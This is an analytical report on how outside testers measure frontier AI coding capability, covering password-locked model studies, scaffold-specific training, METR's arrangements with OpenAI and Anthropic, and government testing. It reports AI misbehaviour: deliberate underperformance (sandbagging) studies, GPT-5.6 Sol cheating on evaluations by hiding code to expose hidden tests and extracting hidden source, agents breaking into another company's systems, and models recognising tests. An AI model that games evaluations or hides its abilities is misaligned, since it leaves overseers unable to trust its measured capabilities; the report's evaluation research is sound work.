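A single success shows that a result is possible with the help described, but it is weak evidence of how often that result would happen. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%. Selective publication makes the problem worse, because a company that tried ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of at least one success to publish. Carlini and Sumner both report failures and false starts, but neither says how many comparable projects Anthropic tried.

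Failures are just as hard to generalise from. If the two rejected papers count as two attempts at the same kind of task, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. The study's stronger evidence is its run records, which show the same mistakes recurring.

How much this matters depends on the wording of a coding trigger. If the trigger is that one engineer with AI agents can port half a million lines in two weeks, the Bun project may be enough to meet it. If the trigger is that agents can do such work reliably or without an expert watching, a tester would need repeated runs and a record of every intervention. For the price of one Bun port, a tester could run the compiler project about eight times. If all eight runs succeeded, the lower limit on the success rate would be 69%, though only for compilers.

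## What fine-tuning reveals that prompting does not

Outsiders can copy Carlini's loop and buy as many tokens as Sumner used, but they often can't copy a developer's fine-tuning. For that they need the model's weights or a training service, enough computing power, and either good examples or tasks that a program can grade.

Testers who don't fine-tune a model will find it hard to measure what they miss, because nobody knows an ordinary model's full ability. Some researchers have therefore hidden a known ability in a model and checked which methods recover it.

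### Models that need a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used 3,837 short programming problems, all of which GPT-4 could solve. They trained Deepseek-7B-Coder, a fairly small model, to solve such problems well when a particular sentence, the password, appeared at the beginning and end of the prompt, and otherwise to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model.

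The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the locked model on GPT-4's solutions. A single solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. The results were similar for mathematics, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

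More examples did not make up for poor quality. When trained on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model improved but often stayed far below its hidden ability. Outside testers may have the same problem with leading models, since it is hard to write better demonstrations than the models already produce.

A tester without good demonstrations can try reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions per round and was trained on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, or 32,000 solutions, it recovered most of its coding ability. The method did worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so weak that a model imitating it produced hardly any correct answers to reinforce.

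Computing power was no obstacle at this scale. Fine-tuning on examples took about one hour per run on a single chip, and reinforcement learning took about three.

### Prompting, steering and training compared

*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tested more methods on two kinds of locked model. One was similar to Greenblatt and colleagues' models, and the other was hardened with circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal signals, as well as its answers, to change when the password is missing (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

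On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On programming problems from the APPS collection, only fine-tuning methods worked on the hardened models. One likely reason is that a prompt only has to push the model towards the right letter in a multiple-choice question, whereas a program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row.

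Steering requires access to the model's internals, so the result also shows that such access doesn't help much unless the tester can use it for training. On similar locked models, the 2026 study still recovered part of the hidden ability without any training or examples, by writing the first words of the model's reply.

Training also seems to be one of the better remedies for deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on a single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of every model that had learned to underperform.

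### Abilities that nobody hid

The locked models had been trained to give good answers whenever they were given the password, so the ability was ready to use. An ordinary model may do badly with a tool because it rarely used that tool in training, and then there may be little ability to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones, and that ordinary failures may take many more examples to fix.

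They tested one part of the objection with very small models that learned to apply chains of simple functions. Models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock as models that learned it only after acquiring the full skill. They still needed only a small number of examples, but the difference suggests that the ease of unlocking an ability depends on how it came to be hidden.

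The programming problems were also far simpler than the work described in coding triggers. Each solution was a single program that had to finish within half a second, and the model had no tools. The experiments are good evidence that prompting can fail to reveal an ability that fine-tuning on one example would reveal, but they can't show how much fine-tuning would add on a software project that takes days.

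### GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex

Developers already train coding versions of their general models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), GPT-5-Codex is GPT-5 with further training on work such as building projects, debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The table gives OpenAI's scores for both models, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* and Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*.

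| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's refactoring tasks | 33.9% | 51.3% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is eight or nine tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI originally announced a score of 74.9% for GPT-5, slightly higher than GPT-5-Codex's, but that was on only 477 of the tasks.

The 17-point gain on refactoring is much larger than the gain on SWE-bench Verified. One of OpenAI's refactoring tasks changes 232 files, whereas a typical fix in SWE-bench Verified changes fewer than ten lines. A tester who used only the public benchmark would have concluded that the extra training made almost no difference. However, the refactoring tasks are OpenAI's own, and neither comparison shows how much a better prompt could have improved GPT-5's results.

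Some of what GPT-5-Codex learned would be hard to put in a prompt. On the shortest 10% of requests from OpenAI's staff, it used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, and on the longest 10% it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. It is harder to write a prompt that makes a model judge correctly which tasks deserve the effort than one that tells it to keep working.

METR compared scaffolds using plain GPT-5, so its results don't include any gain from fine-tuning. Outsiders could still test the fine-tuned version, GPT-5-Codex, which was available in Codex at launch and through OpenAI's API eight days later.

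### Training a model inside its scaffold

OpenAI recommends GPT-5-Codex only for coding in Codex or similar environments. A model trained by reinforcement learning in one scaffold adapts to that scaffold's editing commands, error messages and way of shortening long histories. A tester who runs it in a different scaffold may lose part of the benefit of that training.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to summarise its own progress during long tasks. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning inside Cursor's own scaffold. The reinforcement learning rewarded summaries that led to success. Cursor reports that these summaries consistently led to fewer errors than summaries produced by a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

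Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training more directly in *LEGO-RL*. They trained one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, separately in three scaffolds and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. They also tested KAT-Coder. Another team had trained that model from the newer Qwen3.6 and reported its results using Claude Code.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.5 before training | Qwen3.5 after training in that scaffold | KAT-Coder's gain over Qwen3.6 |
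|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 3.4 points |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 4.2 points |

The gains of 6 to 9 points are probably slightly overstated, because each final score is the best of several measurements on the same benchmark during training. Du and colleagues take KAT-Coder's results as a sign that gains in one scaffold may not carry over to another, though they can't identify the cause. The pattern isn't entirely clear, since KAT-Coder gained even more in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

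Some of the improvement came from behaviors that a tester could also request in a prompt. In OpenHands, the share of runs in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. It is unknown how much of the gain a simple instruction to reread files would have produced.

Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks and kept 2,699 for training, mainly those that a test model solved sometimes but not always. When they trained on a random sample of unscreened tasks, the model didn't improve. Three passes through the final set, with eight attempts per task, come to about 65,000 attempts. An attempt in OpenHands takes about 15 minutes on average, so running them one after another would take almost two years.

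The wrong scaffold can make useful training look harmful. In *CoTrace* (2026), a fine-tuned checkpoint solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with an outside scaffold, 10 percentage points less than the model it came from. With a scaffold adapted to it, the same checkpoint solved 35.0%. Much of the difference came from a drop in runs that ended without any fix at all, from 155 to 64.

Other studies disagree about how well such training carries over:

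- In *DCAS* (2026), training on examples from one scaffold also helped in scaffolds the model had never seen.
- *Harness-S* (2026) reports that gains persisted in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but the model still did better in the scaffold used for training.
- In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model fine-tuned for the scaffold SWE-agent beat the original model inside that scaffold but not without it.

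Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a large gain. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on attempts from four scaffolds. Its score rose by less than 1 point on average, which was not statistically significant, while the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.13 points. The result is weak evidence about what a leading developer can achieve, because the model solved only about 6% of the tasks and learned from a fixed set of old attempts, whereas Du and colleagues' model kept making new ones.

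### Revealing an ability or teaching one

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes separating the two cases by what the model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach creates a capability.

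A common form of reinforcement learning rewards success but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best result under this rule is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*),

where *p*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is its probability after training, *R*(*y*) is the reward, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and *β* is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(5), or about 148.

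Fine-tuning that raises a model's success rate on a task from 1% to 60% multiplies its odds of success by about 150. A tester could have seen this apparently new skill without any training, because 100 attempts at the original rate would have had a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the original chance was one in a billion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 7 million. To succeed at that task, the model would need new information, such as demonstrations from a stronger model.

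Giving a model many attempts at each task is a rough way to check whether training has added new abilities. If training raises the success rate on single attempts but not the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts, it has probably just made existing abilities more reliable. Both measures rose with Composer 2, and Cursor concludes that training also extended the range of problems the model could solve.

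The amount of information a model takes in during training gives another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it as

EDL = Σ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's prediction error, in bits, on example *i* before it trains on that example, and *L* is the final model's average error on new examples. Suppose that two models learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 1,000 examples. Both start by guessing, with an error of 1 bit, and end at 0.2 bits. If the first reaches 0.2 after five examples, its total is about 5 × 0.8 = 4 bits. If the second improves steadily over all 1,000, its total is about 400 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already.

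*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models and found that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Much of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning may therefore come from abilities the model already had.

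A tester still needs a control to interpret a particular gain. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared a suspected hidden behaviour with behaviours the researchers had no reason to expect. The model Gemma learned to express distress when the researchers trained 5% of the available parameters, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. For coding, a tester could train an older model, known to lack the ability, on the same examples. If it improved just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

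Even poor examples can raise a score. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from the weak model, performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The gain was too small to explain their main results, but a tester who skipped this check could wrongly credit such a gain to good demonstrations.

If a developer already uses a specially trained coding model, that model counts towards a coding trigger whether the training unlocked an existing ability or taught a new one. The distinction matters more for a released model, because anyone with fine-tuning access may need only a few examples to unlock an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes more data and skill.

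### Fine-tuning without the weights

With a supervised fine-tuning service, a tester uploads examples, the developer's computers train the model on them, and the tester can then use the modified model. In 2024, METR fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. This is one of the few published cases of an outside evaluator fine-tuning what was then a leading closed model.

Testers can also use such a service for a simple form of reinforcement learning. They collect the model's answers, grade them, upload the best ones as training data and repeat, as in the password experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues think this would work with fine-tuning access alone, though more complex behaviour may require the expertise of an AI company. On long coding tasks, the tester would also have to pay for a very large number of attempts.

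The developer could instead run the training at the tester's request. The tester would benefit from the developer's engineers and training software, but would have to trust the developer to make a serious effort. The tester could supply the training tasks and keep a separate set secret for the final test. The tester could also use the errors recorded in the training logs to calculate how much information the model took in.

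Redwood Research describes a more convenient option for evaluations, which is to prompt a "helpful-only" model that follows instructions without the usual refusals. The same model can be used to test many abilities, whereas task-specific fine-tuning has to be repeated for each task. Using a helpful-only model would remove failures caused by refusals, but it wouldn't give the model practice with an unfamiliar tool.

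With open weights, outsiders can sometimes get better results from a model than its developer did. After Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 further, it scored 3 to 6 points higher than the developer's newer release, Qwen3.6, in all three scaffolds.

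## What developers have let METR test and read

Outside testers can't find out by experiment how much more a developer gets out of a closed model than they do, but they can ask. In 2025, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" as part of its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Over the next year or so, developers gave METR more answers, then access to internal models, and eventually some of their internal data.

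### OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, a little longer than GPT-5's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely, within six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep themselves running independently of humans.

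That conclusion would be unreliable if there were a much better way to run the model, so METR looked for one. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. With Codex, METR estimated a horizon of under an hour, though it could not use exactly the same tasks. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised the main estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

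METR could not check for itself whether OpenAI had better methods in-house or internal results that contradicted METR's, so it relied on OpenAI's answers. The table lists those answers next to the checks METR would otherwise have needed to do.

| OpenAI's assertion | Check it replaced |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | Trying OpenAI's in-house scaffolds and tools |
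| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | Reading OpenAI's own test results |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute | Working out that trend from OpenAI's compute figures |
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Fine-tuning the model or inspecting its training |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor | Inspecting the training data and rewards |
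| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or give it security-critical functions without some human oversight | Inspecting how OpenAI used the model in-house |
| Confidential information about the assumptions in METR's six-month forecast | Learning, for example, how long OpenAI has its models before release |

METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them. The first answer matters most for coding scores. If it was true, OpenAI had no secret tool that it knew would drastically improve the result. But a tool that made the time horizon 50% longer might not count as a drastic improvement, and OpenAI could not report techniques its engineers had yet to discover. A number would be easier to check later than the word "drastically". For example, OpenAI could have stated its best internal score on tasks that METR had also run.

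METR had little time for elicitation. It received what became the final checkpoint on 7 November 2025. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

METR's forecast allowed for OpenAI having equally capable models in-house 60 days before release, a figure METR chose before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. If time horizons double every four months, a 60-day lead makes the internal horizon about 1.4 times the public one, and a 120-day lead makes it twice as long. METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which it rounded up generously to 20 hours. OpenAI then supplied confidential information, and METR judged that the 20-hour limit was justified. Readers can't check that judgment because they don't know OpenAI's actual lead.

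### Internal models from four companies

A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR directly test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was. The exercise assessed companies rather than individual models, so its timing did not depend on a product release.

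METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in reimplementing a program, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public reports and what the companies told it. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code.

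These findings fit the compiler and Bun projects, in which agents could test their work at every step. They don't show how far ahead of the public models the internal ones were. METR tested both kinds, so it may have had the data to compare them, but its executive summary and progress report give no scores for the internal models. METR also says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

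Any company could leave the exercise without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The company with the most awkward results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced these decisions.

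### Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was safe

In the third engagement, in May 2026, METR read a developer's argument instead of testing a model. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had needed to rely on that evidence alone.

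Most of METR's criticism concerned a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". If this was the survey of 16 people in the Opus 4.6 system card, then even if all 16 had answered "no", the result would be compatible with about 17% of similar staff saying "yes".

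Another objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before that, which could add to the risk. A company might truthfully report that AI couldn't replace any of its researchers even if its models were improving twice as fast as before.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not do research and development in key areas, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company that had automated part of its research might not announce it.

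METR assessed Anthropic's revised version in a second document, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR recommends reading the original review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. In the updated review, METR notes that Anthropic's case depends substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outsider who reproduced every public score still couldn't check that part of the argument.

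### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

OpenAI gave more help with elicitation for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) received a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards. Yet METR got three very different time horizons and considered none of them robust, because the model cheated so often.

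METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran with the ReAct scaffold, METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested before.

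| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The choice of scoring method had mattered much less before. METR found cheating in 14 of 385 runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting those runs as successes lengthened the horizon by a factor of 1.4, from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 3 hours 50 minutes, compared with a factor of at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

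Results can diverge widely depending on how the tester counts runs in which the model cheats. Suppose that in ten runs of a long task, the model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three of the remaining five) if the tester discards the runs with cheating.

The tester wants to know how often the model would have succeeded without cheating. In the example, the answer could be anything from 30% to 80%, depending on how the model would otherwise have done in the five runs where it cheated. It would have failed most of them if it cheats only when it is stuck, but it might have passed them all if it cheats because that is quicker. A tester who discards these runs is assuming that the model would have done as well in them as in the rest.

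This uncertainty greatly affects the time horizon. With the slope used earlier, about 0.6 in log-odds per doubling, raising the success rate from 30% to 80% at every length would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 3.7 doublings, or roughly 13-fold. METR also has few long tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative ones with no data. This helps explain why the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

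Better elicitation alone cannot show which figure is right, because the tester still has to decide how to count the runs in which the model cheats. A better scaffold may help the model solve more tasks honestly, but it may also help it find exploits. If OpenAI had run the same tasks with its best in-house tools and got the same results as METR, their horizon estimates could still have differed by a factor of 24 if they counted the cheating runs differently.

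The tasks and instructions would have to change too. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, so clearly banning cheating might reduce it. Testers could also remove the bugs that the model exploited and rerun those tasks. If the model then solved them without cheating, the higher estimates would look more plausible. To tell 71 hours from 270, METR would also need more tasks of that length.

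METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

### Records of AI use inside the companies

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that tests of public models are becoming less informative. Outsiders could look at records of how much work AI does inside a developer instead of trying to reproduce the developer's results. These records cover the developer's real models, tools and projects, including ones that no outside tester can use.

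Anthropic keeps an index of this kind. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was still under human supervision when it led work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The increase could reflect a better model, better scaffolds or staff more willing to delegate, and the index can't separate these causes. The cause may not matter for a trigger based on how much research AI does, but it matters a great deal for judging whether outsiders are under-eliciting a released model.

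OpenAI's figures are less favorable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour agent tasks still needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, even if none failed. This result should not be compared directly with METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 4–8 hours may be the agent's running time rather than the time a person would need, and staff may have intervened to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

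Staff impressions are even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Over the same period, Anthropic's models improved only about twice as fast as before.

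Both figures could be roughly right if they measure different things. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, discusses why more code need not speed up research equally. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects even if coding took no time. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with these assumptions, and in practice researchers can partly make up for a shortage of other work by running more experiments.

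The estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to the Indian Express, the main result is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Improvement was measured with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

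Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

Including unreleased models visibly changed the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (called thezvi earlier in this report) argues that someone looking only at public models could still see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks that explanation no longer works once internal models are included. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests that public evidence had given even experienced evaluators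 the wrong impression.

Three of these models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The first was still unreleased on 5 November, over three months after its training ended. That is longer than the 60 days METR had assumed for OpenAI, but this is a different company, and the dates don't show how much better the model was than public ones.

Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company gave METR benchmark scores for those models. The estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on tests that Anthropic ran itself. METR could examine how consistent the scores were with one another and question the staff, but neither of these reproduces the scores.

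The inside data nevertheless led METR to a less reassuring view than it had taken in May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The models had also changed since May, so better access does not fully explain METR's change of view. Still, this is the clearest case here of internal records raising doubts about whether a threshold had been crossed, a question that public scores could not have settled.

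### Who could block publication

An evaluator with good access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. METR's agreements with the companies varied widely. One covered a short review in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which used only Anthropic's internal version of that report.

| METR's work | Published | The company's rights |
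|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Frontier Risk Report | May 2026 | Companies could redact their own non-public information but could not block the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | October 2026 | Anthropic could block or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic | November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

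In both OpenAI evaluations, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check its reports only for confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For example, if OpenAI had revealed that an in-house scaffold doubled a model's scores, METR might have been unable to publish that. METR warns readers not to treat the reports as robust formal oversight.

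Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders with only METR's word for much of the case. METR at least published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

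### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, which misses what happens earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier.

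Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

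On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up the right to block their publications. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

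These terms are much better than those for METR's November assessment, which began earlier under a separate agreement. They might also let METR measure the elicitation gap directly. METR could run a set of coding tasks with the best public model and scaffold, then with Anthropic's best internal ones. Also running each model with the other's scaffold would help separate the model's share of any difference from the scaffold's. Anthropic might consider the details of its scaffold confidential, but METR could probably publish the size of the gap without them. METR has not announced such a test.

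OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can get access to checkpoints, source code and training data where their work needs it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

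All of this concerns alignment and safeguards. Access to checkpoints could also help measure coding ability, but OpenAI has not included such measurement in the first phase. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. These restrictions are serious for elicitation, because an outsider may learn of a better scaffold only through an engineer's passing remark. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

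METR had also tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second report by the end of November. A repeat could measure how far each company's internal models are ahead of its public ones by comparing their scores on the same tasks. METR could publish the four gaps without naming the companies, which would avoid the comparisons it was reluctant to make in the first round.

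## What government testers can demand and what they have had

Most government testing so far has depended on voluntary agreements with the companies, as METR's access did, although governments can pass laws that might get their testers more time and better tools. Government testers have sometimes had only a few days per model, and most of their testing has concentrated on hacking, weapons and misbehaviour more than on software engineering.

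### A week with Opus 4.6

Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had one week to assess the model's hacking ability. Anthropic reports that CAISI gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone, had it help specialists with real tasks, and used tens of millions of tokens. The testing uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, so a week was enough to show the model had some dangerous abilities.

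It was probably too little to show that the model lacked others. If CAISI spent 90 million tokens on 200 challenges, it averaged 450,000 per challenge. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt, more than half of that 90 million.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. At the UK institute's average of about $10 per run, one pass through 200 challenges would cost around $2,000. The short window, a cap on how fast CAISI could use the model, and a choice of easy challenges are each possible explanations for the low total.

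Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each of its own hacking challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a tester who tried each challenge once could expect a lower score. At 450,000 tokens per attempt, making 30 attempts at each of 200 challenges would take 2.7 billion tokens. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts CAISI made.

AISI had three working days to test an early checkpoint of the same model for sabotage of AI safety research. It found none, but warned that it had tried only a few scenarios and that the model was good at recognising tests. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January and decided not to give a formal assessment, because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. When a tester doesn't have enough time, declining to give an assessment is better than ruling something out on weak evidence.

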